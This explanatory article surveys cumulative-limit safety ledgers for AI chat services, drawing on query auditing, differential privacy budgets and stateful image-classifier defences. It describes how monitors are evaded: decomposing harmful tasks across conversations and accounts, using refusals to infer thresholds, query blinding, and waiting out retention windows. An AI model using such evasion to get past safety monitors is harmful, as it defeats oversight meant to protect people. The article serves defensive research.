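# Keeping user query histories across conversations to enforce cumulative limits on AI answers

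## Why a cumulative limit needs memory

AI chat services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude refuse some requests because the answer would help someone build a weapon, break into a computer system or do other serious harm. They mostly judge each request or conversation separately. A cumulative limit instead caps the total hazardous help one user may receive over time, even if each answer looks harmless on its own. To enforce it, a service must keep records of what it told that user in earlier conversations, which it does not need for checking a single conversation.

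A request is one message that a user sends to the model. A conversation is a series of requests and answers that the model reads together. A new conversation starts without the earlier text unless the service has stored some of it and adds it back. An account is the identity a user signs in with, and it stays the same across conversations.

The cumulative limit is also called a budget. A charge is the amount of the budget that one answer uses up, and the ledger is the stored record from which the service computes how much the user has used so far. Deciding how large a charge an answer deserves is a separate hard problem, but the problem of keeping records remains however the service sets the charges.

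### Two decision rules

A monitor is the safety check that decides whether an answer goes out. A stateless monitor sees only the current request or conversation. A stateful monitor also uses stored information from earlier conversations. Write q_t for the request at step t, a_t for the answer, and S_(t-1) for whatever the service has stored before the request arrives:

- Stateless rule: decision = f(q_t)
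- Stateful rule: decision = g(q_t, S_(t-1)), and after the answer S_t = h(S_(t-1), q_t, a_t)

In the simplest ledger, S is a single number, the sum of all charges so far. Given a budget B and a charge c_t for the next answer, the service answers if S_(t-1) + c_t is at most B, and then adds c_t to the total. A refusal doesn't change the total, since the user has received no answer.

How much an answer counts toward the limit depends on the answer itself, but the service has to decide whether to allow it before sending it. The service can estimate the amount from the request, or it can generate the answer and hold it back for checking. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, point out that holding it back makes the user wait longer for the first word. If the service streams the text as the model produces it, blocking the answer later cannot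 take back the text already on the user's screen.

Suppose that a harmful task needs 10 pieces of information, that each piece adds 1 to the user's count, and that the cap is 3. If the count restarts with each conversation, the user can get all 10 pieces in four conversations, three in each of the first three and one in the fourth. Lowering the cap to 1 barely helps, because the user then needs ten conversations, which are easy to open. If the count instead carries over across the account's conversations, the user gets three pieces and the service refuses the other seven, in that conversation and in every later one.

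A stateless service could still block the task by always refusing everyone the same one of the ten pieces, because the task fails if any piece is missing. But it would also refuse every student, nurse or network administrator who wants only that piece. This raises the benign denial rate, the share of legitimate requests that a defence blocks.

Sun and colleagues argue that a better classifier does not solve this problem, because the attacker's request and the student's can be word for word the same. They built 91 tasks that models refuse when asked outright, broke them into 365 units of functionality, and collected 11,393 benign requests for those same units, or about 31 per unit. This shows that the overlap exists, but not how common such requests are in real traffic.

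According to Sun and colleagues, most services still rely on stateless defences. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, likewise observe that standard monitors treat conversations in isolation. One such monitor, described by Zhang, Xia and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, has Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. This is useful for harm that shows up within a conversation, but even if the monitor flagged 100% instead of 78%, it could miss a user who collects one piece in each of ten conversations, because each conversation may contain nothing to flag.

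Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged the limits of checking each interaction separately. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding the data is not sufficient, because sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that its existing safety systems for customers with zero data retention evaluate each interaction individually. Under a zero data retention contract, the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after answering. Both companies were announcing products that look across interactions, so they had a commercial reason to stress the weakness of separate checks. Anthropic's product entered public beta on 23 November 2026, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

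### Harm that no single answer contains

Decomposition means splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combining the answers. Most filters rely on the assumption that a harmful result requires at least one harmful answer, which decomposition breaks. An output filter could catch a jailbreak, since a jailbreak tricks the model into producing forbidden text, but decomposition may not produce any forbidden text.

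Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, put a number on this. They start from a question whose answer the service wants to withhold, and ask how much closer a series of permitted answers brings someone to it. Let p₀ be the probability that the person assigns to the correct answer beforehand, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is then:

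leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm measures how far the belief has moved, and the factor in front discounts movement that ends at a low probability. The logarithm alone would give the same score to a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both are ninefold. But after the second rise, the person still knows practically nothing. With the extra factor (and natural logarithms), the first rise scores 1.98 and the second 0.02. Only movement towards a forbidden answer counts, so becoming certain of a harmless conclusion adds nothing to the leakage.

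To measure this leakage, Glukhov and colleagues took multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry and kept those that a safety filter flagged as unsafe. They compared a small model's confidence in the correct option before and after it queried a larger model protected by the same filter. With one small model, decomposition leaked an average of 0.95 on the biology questions, compared with 0.43 for a standard automated jailbreak. It also triggered fewer flags per attack, 0.34 compared with 1.15. The leakage gap was narrower on the chemistry questions, 0.48 compared with 0.32, and was not statistically significant for that model.

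The question sets are small (35 in biology, 64 in chemistry), the models date from 2024, and choosing the right option on a test is very different from carrying anything out. Still, the result raises a concern about grading answers one by one, because the method that leaked more also triggered the filter less. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) has since found that decomposition across separate sessions also works on some newer models.

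### How the leakage adds up

The formal result that matters most for a budget concerns many answers together. Suppose a service has a mechanism which guarantees that any one exchange leaks at most ε on average, whatever the question and whoever asks it. Glukhov and colleagues assume that the user can open fresh conversations at will, so the mechanism cannot take earlier exchanges into account. They prove that after k exchanges:

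total leakage ≤ kε + D

Here D measures how strongly each answer depends on the earlier ones, beyond the dependence that arises because they all bear on the same forbidden answer. The bound is an upper limit, so a hundred answers may leak far less than 100ε. But the service has lost its guarantee, because you can infer very little about the safety of a thousand answers from knowing that each one is safe to within ε.

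A service without memory could in principle make ε small enough, but this would make it less useful. The mechanism proposed in the same paper gives the real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as a blank. To meet the guarantee, t must equal ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak, capped at 1. The service's usefulness falls to a fraction t of what it was.

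In the earlier example, with D at zero, the worst answer leaks 1 unit, the total must stay under 3, and the user may ask 10 questions, so ε and t are both 0.3. On average, seven answers in ten come back blank, and someone who asks only one question faces the same odds. If the user may ask 1,000 questions, 997 in 1,000 come back blank. A service with a ledger can give the first three answers in full and refuse from the fourth on. The memoryless service also cannot enforce k, because k limits how many questions one user asks and the service has no record of them.

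The dependence term also affects whether a ledger can simply add up the information each answer reveals. Glukhov and colleagues show that D vanishes when the model's outputs are deterministic, or independent of each other given the forbidden answer. In that case the plain sum is a safe upper bound. Otherwise the sum can be too low. For example, a four-digit code can be split into two random numbers that add up to it, dropping any carry past the fourth digit. Either number alone reveals nothing about the code, so a ledger that scores each answer separately would record zero twice, even though the user has the entire code. Repetition can make the sum too high, because the ledger counts the same piece again each time the user asks for it, though the user learns nothing new.

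A system can handle repetition by storing which pieces a user has received instead of a running total. Isak and Dressman keep a record for each user that can be read as "k of n components" of a given harmful task, where duplicates don't count. Sun and colleagues use a similar record, which they call a capability ledger. Each released answer adds its pieces to the set, and the task succeeds once the set is complete.

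Their ledger, though, lists what the attacker actually holds. A service can only estimate that from the requests it can attribute to one user. If it splits one attacker's requests across several histories, it can miss the attack. It can also block unrelated people if it merges their requests into one history, because their harmless questions can together look like an attack.

Glukhov and colleagues drew much of this mathematics from privacy research, where differential privacy had already provided a way to budget leakage across many queries.

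### Product memory is a different thing

A chat product that remembers its users does not necessarily keep the ledger a cumulative limit needs. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a personalisation feature that can pick up preferences and details from past chats so that people spend less time repeating themselves. It does not retain every detail, and users can correct what it remembers, delete it, or switch the feature off.

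Product memory is selective, and users can edit or delete it. Those properties suit a convenience, but any one of them would stop a ledger from enforcing a cumulative limit. A ledger has to record every answer that counts toward the limit, even if it seems irrelevant to the next conversation. Only the service can be allowed to write to it, because a user who can edit the entries can change how much of the budget remains. Users also can't be allowed to delete it, because deletion would restore the full budget. Unlike product memory, which exists to help the user, a ledger exists to restrict what the user can get.

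Turning off ChatGPT's Memory does not disable what OpenAI's help page describes as limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one such use, the "safety summary", a short factual note about earlier conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the note, the service keeps it for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. As of May 2026, the summaries covered self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI said it may explore biology and cyber safety later.

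A safety summary makes the monitor stateful by carrying information between conversations, but it doesn't count answers against a limit. It can prompt the model to be careful, but it doesn't record how many more pieces of information the user may receive. In OpenAI's internal tests on hard cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. The company didn't publish the underlying rates, so the size of these gains is hard to judge. It also scored the summaries for factual accuracy, and they averaged 4.34 out of 5. That may be accurate enough for prompting caution, but a ledger used to lock people out probably needs to be more accurate.

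### What a service has to decide

Anyone who wants to build such a ledger has to settle four questions, and the ten-piece example gives a feel for each.

The service could store the number 3, a list of the three pieces, or the full text of the conversations. Storing only the number reveals the least about the user, but the service then cannot tell a repeated piece from a new one, or recompute the number if an answer later turns out to have been more hazardous than anyone thought.

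To enforce a cumulative limit, a service must choose a linkage key, the identifier under which it groups requests, such as an account, an organisation or a payment card. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender can track each user under a stable account. But if one person can hold four accounts, a cap of 3 pieces per account allows them 12, and the task needs only 10. Grouping a whole company under one key causes the opposite problem, because three employees who each ask one innocent question use up the cap and leave nothing for a fourth.

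The service deletes stored data after the retention window, and the user's budget then refills unless the service keeps the running total longer. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5. If a ledger reset on that schedule, a patient user could get the tenth piece on day 90.

The provider also has to decide who may see a user's history, because a list of the hazardous topics someone has asked about is sensitive whether the reader is an employee of the provider, the user's employer or a court. Showing users how much of their limit remains would help honest users understand a refusal, but it would also reveal to dishonest users which answers the service considers dangerous. In Anthropic's new system for businesses, the customer can keep the stored activity in its own cloud account, and warnings go to the customer's staff for review.

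## Earlier ledgers in databases and differential privacy

Long before chat services existed, database researchers had to deal with answers that are harmless separately but harmful together. A statistical database holds records about individuals, such as census returns or patient files, but lets users ask only for totals, averages and other summaries. Users can sometimes work out one person's record by combining a few summaries. Query auditing is one remedy. The system logs the queries it has answered for each user and refuses a new one if its answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal a value in someone's record.

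Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, explained why ordinary access control can't enforce cumulative limits. Access control determines whether a user may read a file, without considering what the user has already learned. Their model instead has two sets for each user, the values the user knows and the values the user must not learn. Each answer can enlarge the known set, and the database is compromised as soon as the two sets share a value.

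Their example is a list of nine political donors. Users can ask only for the total given by donors who share an attribute, such as an industry or a region. There are 12 such totals, each covering three donors, and together they are enough to work out how much each donor gave.

A user needs even less from the database if they already know something about the donors. The sugar industry gave $120,000 and the northeast gave $90,000. Two donors belong to both groups and each group has one other donor, so the $30,000 difference between the totals is also the difference between those two donors' contributions. Anyone who already knows that the other northeastern donor gave $60,000 can work out that the other sugar donor gave $90,000. A log of answers does not show what a user already knew, and neither does an AI service's query history. In the ten-piece task, a cap of three pieces does not stop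 someone who got the other seven from a textbook.

Dobkin and colleagues also worked out a limit on the number of queries. Suppose that every query adds up exactly k records, that no two queries share more than r records, and that the user knows l values in advance. To learn one more value, the user then needs at least this many queries:

1 + (k − (l + 1)) / r

With k = 10, r = 1 and l = 0, the minimum is 10 queries, so a system that stops each user after nine is safe against anyone working alone. This is already a very tight cumulative limit per user. If queries may share three records instead of one, the minimum drops to four and the system has to stop after three. The overlap rule also stops a hospital researcher from asking about all patients and then about those who had a certain treatment, if more than r patients had it.

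### Auditing sums

An auditor, the program that checks the queries, can be less crude if it calculates what the answers reveal. Say the database holds the salaries A, B and C, and the user has learned that A + B + C = 150. The auditor must now refuse a query for A + B, because if the answer were 100, the user could subtract it from 150 and find that C is 50.

The auditor has to check each new query against all the earlier answers together, because comparing it with them one at a time can miss a disclosure. Suppose three salaries satisfy A + B = 10, B + C = 12 and A + C = 14. Any two of these sums reveal nobody's salary, but all three together give A = 6, B = 4 and C = 8, so an auditor that has answered the first two has to refuse the third.

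The general test treats each answered sum as a row of ones and zeros. The row has a column for every person in the database, with a one for each person the sum covers. A user can add, subtract and scale the answers, which amounts to doing the same to the rows. The user can therefore work out a person's value exactly when some combination of rows has a one in that person's column and zeros everywhere else. To check a new query, the auditor adds its row and simplifies the whole table by Gaussian elimination, the standard way of solving simultaneous equations. In the first example:

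- before: (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0)
- after: (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1)

The row (0, 0, 1) stands for C alone, so the auditor refuses the query and removes the query's row. A query is safe to answer if no simplified row has exactly one non-zero entry.

With n people, the table can have at most n independent rows, and a query that only combines earlier ones tells the user nothing new, so it needs no storage. Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, used this kind of reduction to fit a user's whole history of answered queries into finite storage. Checking a new query takes time proportional to n². For 1,000 people that is roughly a million steps, which a modern computer can do quickly, but for a million people it is a trillion steps per query. The auditor also needs a separate table for each user. Chin and Ozsoyoglu recommended the technique for small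 databases.

The order of the questions also affects how much a user can learn. A user who first asks for A + B can still get B + C, but one who first asks for A + B + C can get nothing more, because any smaller sum would expose somebody. Chin and Ozsoyoglu showed that releasing as much information as possible without exposing anyone is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves every large case quickly. An AI service that counts answers against a limit in the order they come has a milder version of this problem, since an honest user may use up the limit on things of little use and then be refused the answer they need.

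The sum test has two further gaps. Shieh and Lin (1999), in *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases*, report that Chin's scheme prohibited updates to the database because allowing them would make its time and storage requirements infinite. Each changed salary is a new unknown and needs a new column, and the auditor can't drop the old column while users still have the old answers. The test also detects only exact disclosure. If A + B is 2 and salaries can't be negative, the user knows that A is between 0 and 2, but the auditor doesn't flag the query.

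### When the refusal gives the answer away

The sum test misses that case because it checks only which people a query covers, not the answer. An auditor that checks the answer can be more precise, but its refusals then reveal information about the data.

Suppose a user asks for the largest of a, b and c, and gets the answer 9. The user then asks for the larger of a and b. If that is also 9, the auditor can safely answer, because the user can't tell whether a or b is the 9. If it is 7, the answer would reveal that c is 9, so the auditor refuses. But the refusal also reveals this to a user who knows that the auditor refuses only when c is 9.

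Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* make the same point with a sum and a maximum. Suppose a user knows that three values add up to 15 and asks for the largest. If the largest is 5, all three must be 5. If it is more than 5, the user doesn't know whose value it is. An auditor that refuses only when the largest is 5 therefore reveals all three values by refusing.

As a remedy, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed in *Simulatable auditing* that the auditor decide whether to refuse a query without looking at the true answer. It may use only the new query and the earlier queries and answers. The user has all of these too and could predict every refusal by running the same check, so a refusal tells them nothing new. The auditor considers every answer to the new query that would fit the record so far, and refuses if any of them would expose someone.

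This means refusing many useful answers. Once the user knows that the largest of the three values is 9, the auditor always has to refuse the larger of a and b, because 7 is always a possible answer. If each of the three values is equally likely to be the largest, the refusal protects c in one case out of three and blocks a harmless answer in the other two. The problem is worse with the sum and the maximum, because the auditor must always refuse the maximum in case all three values are equal, which is hardly ever true of real salaries. The sum test avoids this problem because it never used the answers.

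*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* treats a refusal to answer a query as another release of information. The auditor works out what the refusal reveals and keeps this in the audit record for later decisions.

An AI service faces the same choice when it sets a charge. If it scores a draft answer and refuses because that draft is hazardous, the refusal can confirm a guess. Someone who asks whether a certain method works learns that it does if the service refuses only when the true answer is yes. Recording nothing for such a refusal, as the simple ledger does, is therefore a mistake. The service can avoid the leak by using only the request and the stored record to set the charge, and by charging for the worst answer the request could get. But it then overcharges everyone whose actual answer would have been mild. Attackers also use refusals as feedback against image classifiers,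 where they need many of them.

### A budget measured in epsilon

Differential privacy removes the need for an auditor to work out what each combination of answers would reveal. The system adds random noise to its answers, and the amount of noise limits how much any answer can depend on one person's record.

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, state the standard definition. Take two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

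P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how far one record can shift the probability of any output, and δ is a small allowance for failure. When δ is zero and ε is 0.1, changing one person's record can make an output at most 1.105 times as likely, so someone who sees the output learns very little about that person. Raising ε to 1 increases that factor to 2.72.

Counts are the easiest case. If someone asks how many people in the dataset smoke, one record can change the count by at most 1, so adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with an average size of 1/ε meets the definition. At ε = 0.1, the average error is 10, so a true count of 130 might come out as 122 or 141. At ε = 1, the average error is 1. A more accurate answer therefore uses more of the budget.

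When the system gives several answers, whether to one user or to many, the factors multiply and so the epsilons add. As Rogers and colleagues put it, "the parameters just add up". Ten answers at ε = 0.1 allow a factor of 1.105¹⁰, or 2.72, the same as one answer at ε = 1. The ledger can therefore be a single number, and the system knows how much each answer will add before giving it. That amount doesn't depend on the question's subject or on what the user already knows, which is a big advantage over auditing.

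Glukhov and colleagues proved a bound for language models that has an extra term for answers that depend on each other. Differential privacy doesn't need this term because each query has to meet its own limit regardless of earlier answers.

Adding up the epsilons can greatly overstate the loss, because the random losses of many queries partly cancel. A result known as advanced composition takes account of this. For k queries that each cost ε, the total is at most

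ε(e^ε − 1)k + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′))

where δ′ is an accepted probability that the bound fails. For 1,000 queries at ε = 0.01, plain addition gives 10. The formula gives about 1.8 if one accepts a failure probability of one in a million. That's a huge difference for anyone who wants to ask many small questions.

### Filters and odometers

The proofs behind both totals held when analysts chose each question in light of earlier answers, but only if the number of queries and the ε of each one were fixed at the start. They didn't cover the way people work, which is to look at a result and then decide whether to stop or to use a larger ε for a more accurate answer.

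Rogers and colleagues defined two tools for this situation. A privacy filter has a fixed total, and before each query it decides whether the analyst may continue or must halt. A privacy odometer has no fixed total and instead gives a running upper limit on the loss so far. A filter that uses plain addition, with a total of 1.0, might run like this:

| Query | ε of the query | Total if answered | Filter's output |
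|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | continue |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | continue |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | continue |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | halt |

The filter halts before the fourth query runs, so the total stays at 0.9. An odometer would show 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and then 1.1 if the analyst ran the fourth query. In the formal version, a halt ends the interaction. An operator could instead let the analyst ask a different query with an epsilon of 0.1, because the blocked query released nothing. Since the filter's decisions depend only on the epsilons and not on the data, its refusals reveal as little about the data as those of a simulatable auditor.

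Rogers and colleagues proved that plain addition is valid for filters and odometers even when the analyst chooses everything along the way. The formula for advanced composition is not valid in that case, because putting the epsilons used so far into it may give a total that is too low. Rogers and colleagues built a filter that comes close to the formula, with somewhat worse constants. They also proved that an odometer must sometimes do slightly worse than a filter, by a factor that grows extremely slowly with the size of the dataset. *DDUO* (2021), which describes a tool for tracking privacy loss while a program runs, likewise reports that choosing the epsilons along the way doesn't loosen the bounds for filters and odometers under plain addition, but loosens them a little under advanced composition.

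The simple hazard ledger follows the same rule as this filter with plain addition. An AI service can copy the arithmetic, but the guarantee holds only if each charge is an upper limit on what the answer adds, given everything the user already has. That limit can be proved for a noisy count but only estimated for a chat answer, and the estimate can be far too low, as with the split four-digit code. Any more complex way of adding up charges, such as a discount for many small ones, would need its own proof that it works against users who adapt their questions to earlier answers.

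### Whose budget it is

A privacy budget belongs to the dataset. Rogers and colleagues describe the filter as a way to cut off access to the dataset, and the user in their model can stand for many analysts who query the same data and coordinate only loosely. If the total budget is 1.0 and two analysts have used 0.4 and 0.5, a newcomer's first query is refused if it would use 0.2. The ledger doesn't need to record how much each analyst has used, and nobody gains by opening ten accounts, because all ten draw on the same budget. However, one busy analyst can use up the budget for everyone, unless the operator renews it.

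Query auditing can keep a separate log for each user or one log for everybody. With separate logs, one person can get A + B + C and a friend can get A + B, and together they can subtract to find C. A shared log lets the auditor refuse the friend's query without needing anyone's name, but the auditor would also refuse the same query from a stranger who had no way of seeing the first person's answer.

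A single budget shared by all users would not work for a chat service. In the earlier ten-piece task, with a cap of 3 across all users, the first three pieces anyone asked for would exhaust the budget, and the service would have to refuse everyone who wanted one of the other seven. With millions of users, ordinary traffic would probably reach the cap almost at once.

A shared budget treats all askers as if they pool their answers. This is workable for a database because adding noise to each answer reduces how much of the budget it uses, and a count of smokers is still useful if it is off by ten. Random errors would make a chat service's instructions much less useful to honest and dishonest users alike. The assumption of pooling is also far too pessimistic for a chat service, since thousands of strangers who each hold one piece of the instructions can't complete the task.

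The danger arises when one person, or a group working together, holds enough of the pieces. A hazard budget therefore has to be tracked for each person or group, which requires the service to decide which requests came from the same source.

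## Stateful defences for image classifiers and how they were defeated

An image classifier is a model that labels pictures, for example as "dog" or "stop sign". Companies sell access to these models over the internet, and attackers try to fool the models with altered pictures. Since 2019, researchers have built stateful monitors that catch such attackers by remembering earlier queries, and other researchers have defeated these monitors. Like an AI service with a hazard budget, the operator of such a monitor has to decide which queries belong together, what to store and when to delete it.

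### Why the attacks need many similar pictures

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The classifier might label a photo of a screw as a dog, although a person can hardly see any difference from the original. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which pixels to change. In a query-based black-box attack, the attacker has no copy and has to find the changes by sending pictures to the service and observing only its outputs.

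The attacker has to test many pictures close to the current one to find which small change brings the classifier nearer to a mistake. The finished picture must also stay close to the original, or a person would notice the change. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) examined three such attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that consecutive attack pictures were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than two randomly chosen photographs.

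None of these pictures has to look suspicious by itself, but ordinary users rarely send hundreds of near-copies of one picture. A stateful defence looks for this pattern using four parts:

- a feature extractor, which turns each picture into a short description that comes out similar for similar pictures
- a query store, which holds the descriptions of earlier pictures
- a distance, which measures how much two descriptions differ
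- a threshold, below which the defence treats the new picture as part of an attack

The service then rejects the query or bans the account. It can't catch someone who builds the adversarial example on their own model and sends only the finished image, because there is no sequence of queries to detect.

### Comparing each picture with the user's own history

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built what they believed was the first defence of this kind against adversarial examples. It keeps a separate store for each account, and they assumed that every new account costs the attacker something, such as a valid credit card or phone number. For each new picture, the service does the following:

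1. It converts the picture into 256 numbers.
2. It measures the distance to every stored picture from the same account and averages the 50 smallest distances.
3. If the average is below the threshold, it bans the account and clears the account's store.
4. Otherwise it returns the label as usual.

The ban can take effect immediately, or after a random number of further queries to make it harder for the attacker to tell which picture triggered it.

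A neural network called a similarity encoder does the conversion in the first step. Chen and colleagues trained it on two kinds of pairs, a picture with a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy of itself, and two different pictures. If e₁ and e₂ are the encodings of the matching pair, e₃ and e₄ those of the different pair, and m is a chosen margin, training minimises:

‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

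The first term pulls matching pictures together, and the second pushes different pictures apart until they are at least m away from each other. A small rotation changes a picture's pixel values dramatically even though the picture looks the same, so comparing raw pixels would have been simpler but less reliable. It would also have required the service to keep a full copy of every picture, which takes more storage and puts users' privacy at greater risk.

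Averaging over 50 neighbours makes the defence more tolerant of honest users. Someone who uploads two nearly identical holiday photos has one very close neighbour, but the other 49 keep the average high. This lets the service set a larger threshold for the same number of false alarms. However, the service can't flag anyone until it has 50 of their pictures. Chen and colleagues chose 50 because using more neighbours raised the threshold only slightly.

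Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures sent in random order. At a service with a million queries a day, that would mean 1,000 false alarms daily, each of which could lead to an honest customer losing their account. They acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate.

The defence was tested on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in 10 classes, against attackers who saw only the classifier's labels. Two standard attacks always succeeded, but one needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, and the other needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. If an attacker loses an account with every detection, fooling the classifier with a single picture takes hundreds or thousands of accounts.

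These counts follow almost entirely from clearing the store after each detection. The defence must then collect another 50 pictures before it can flag anything, so it can flag at most one query in 51. That limit is about 289 detections for the attack with 14,720 queries and about 6,376 for the one with 325,200, so the defence caught both attacks about as often as its design allowed. The number of accounts an attacker needs is therefore roughly the number of queries divided by 51, and a more efficient attack would need far fewer accounts even if the defence never missed.

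### Query blinding

Chen and colleagues also attacked their own defence, using a strategy they called query blinding. The defence relies on the assumption that pictures serving the same search must look alike. The attacker therefore disguises each picture before sending it, so that the label still reveals how the classifier would have labelled the original. The disguise has to be strong enough to evade the similarity check without making the label uninformative, and these aims conflict.

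The strategy weakened the assumption but did not overturn it. Some disguises, such as random noise, ruined the attack almost completely. Changing the brightness worked better, with 55% of attacks succeeding, but still triggered 264 detections on average. The most effective disguise, produced by a neural network trained for the purpose, succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections. The same attack triggered only 12 against a simpler defence that compared raw pixels, so the similarity encoder forced the attacker to use about eight times as many accounts.

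Chen and colleagues then estimated how long the attack would take someone using a single account. They assumed the attacker knows which query would trigger a detection, and so can wait until the service has deleted the old pictures before continuing. With a retention window of 100 hours, 97 waits add up to 9,700 hours, or more than 13 months.

If the service instead keeps the last 10,000 pictures, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending unrelated pictures. At the price Google then charged for its image service, the roughly 970,000 queries would cost about $1,500, compared with about $20 without the defence.

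Keeping the records was cheap. Google's limit of 1,800 queries a minute let one user send at most 10.8 million pictures in 100 hours. At 512 bytes per picture, that user's records would take up 5.5 gigabytes, which Chen and colleagues priced at $0.14 a month. Few users would come near the limit.

### Blacklight's shared store

Li, Shan and colleagues designed Blacklight on the assumption that accounts cost an attacker almost nothing, so they replaced the separate stores with one store for all users. Even if an attacker sends one picture from each of a thousand accounts, Blacklight compares every new picture with the previous ones. It also rejects suspicious queries instead of banning accounts, so an honest user who triggers a false alarm loses only one answer.

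A shared store grows much faster than a personal one, and the comparison has to be quick. Blacklight reduces each picture to a fingerprint of 50 hashes. A hash is a fixed-length code that a computer can calculate easily from some data but can't easily turn back into the data. The procedure has five steps:

1. Round the pixel values to coarse steps of 50 on a scale that runs from 0 to 255, so that tiny changes mostly disappear.
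2. Line up all the values in a row and cut it into overlapping windows. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 windows of 20 values each.
3. Hash every window together with a secret random number, called a salt.
4. Keep the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order.
5. Reject the query if more than 25 of them match those of any one stored picture.

If an attacker changes one value by enough to survive the rounding, at most 20 of the 3,053 windows change, so usually all 50 hashes in the fingerprint stay the same. Two different photographs share few or no windows, so their fingerprints hardly overlap. Because the salt is secret, attackers can't calculate the fingerprints themselves to check a picture before sending it.

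A hash takes up to 32 bytes, so a fingerprint of 50 hashes takes up to 1,600. Li, Shan and colleagues estimate that a million queries need about 2 gigabytes of storage. For each hash, the store lists the earlier pictures that produced it. The service looks up a new picture's 50 hashes and counts which earlier picture comes up most often. In the researchers' tests, this took about the same time however many pictures the store held, whereas comparing one ImageNet photograph pixel by pixel with a million others took 23 minutes on their server. The service clears the store periodically, for example once a day, and picks a new salt.

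In the original tests, which covered five attacks on four sets of pictures, Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded, usually after two to seven queries. For four of the attacks, it flagged at least 95% of the queries. The fifth, which moves more slowly and starts from a different picture, took 19 to 48 queries to detect, and Blacklight flagged between 62% and 95% of its queries. When flagged queries were rejected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pictures triggered a false alarm.

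On CIFAR-10, Li, Shan and colleagues compared this with the 2019 defence, which flagged less than 2% of the attack queries, as expected, because it can flag at most one query in 51. When attackers carried on after each detection, 78% to 100% of their attacks succeeded against it. This comparison assumes that new accounts are free. Chen and colleagues did not make that assumption.

Clearing the store every day did little to help an attacker in a test by Li, Shan and colleagues. The attacker stopped after every rejection and continued once the store was empty. Because each reset gained the attacker only a query or so, the fastest attack needed 1,092 resets on average, or about three years for one picture.

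### What a rejection gives away

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, showed that the attacker doesn't need three years. Rejected queries are useful to the attacker, although Blacklight's design treats them as wasted. A rejection shows that the picture was too close to an earlier one, and a label shows that it was far enough away. Refusals leak information here just as they did with the database auditors that gave away salaries by refusing queries. An attacker can use them to learn roughly where the threshold lies and keep the pictures just different enough to pass, whereas an attacker using query blinding has to guess how strong the disguise should be.

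Feng and colleagues added this kind of adaptation to six existing attacks. They tested Blacklight on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebaHQ, a collection of faces. Each attack tried to fool the classifier on 100 pictures and could send up to 100,000 queries per picture. Without the adaptation, all six failed completely:

| Pictures | Success without adaptation | Success with adaptation, across six attacks | Average queries for the most successful attack |
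|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 81% to 99% | 1,540 |
| ImageNet | 0% | 38% to 100% | 10,551 |
| CelebaHQ | 0% | 73% to 100% | 7,719 |

On ImageNet, three of the six adapted attacks succeeded half the time or less, but an attacker can choose the best one. Feng and colleagues also tested PIHA, which uses a shared store like Blacklight's with a different kind of image hash, and a defence for a classifier that detects malicious software. For every defence and dataset they tried, at least one adapted attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. Query blinding had mostly failed against the same defences. The main exception was an attack that sometimes finds a mistake within two or three queries, before there is much of a pattern to detect.

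The adaptation was also cheap. One of the attacks needs about 900 queries on CIFAR-10 without a defence and about 1,540 with Blacklight. At typical prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, Blacklight raised the cost of fooling the classifier by less than a dollar. The largest increase Feng and colleagues reported was about $18.

Chen and colleagues had noticed in 2019 that a ban leaks information in the same way. But in their design the attacker loses an account with each ban, and they estimated that learning enough about the encoder would take thousands of accounts. They also suggested delaying bans to certain points in the query count, so that the attacker can't tell which picture was responsible. One version of the delay would give the attacker at most 10% more queries before each ban, reducing the number of accounts needed for their best attack from 97 to 88. Blacklight treats honest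 users more gently, so an attacker can get similar information with a single query and probe the threshold with almost no penalty.

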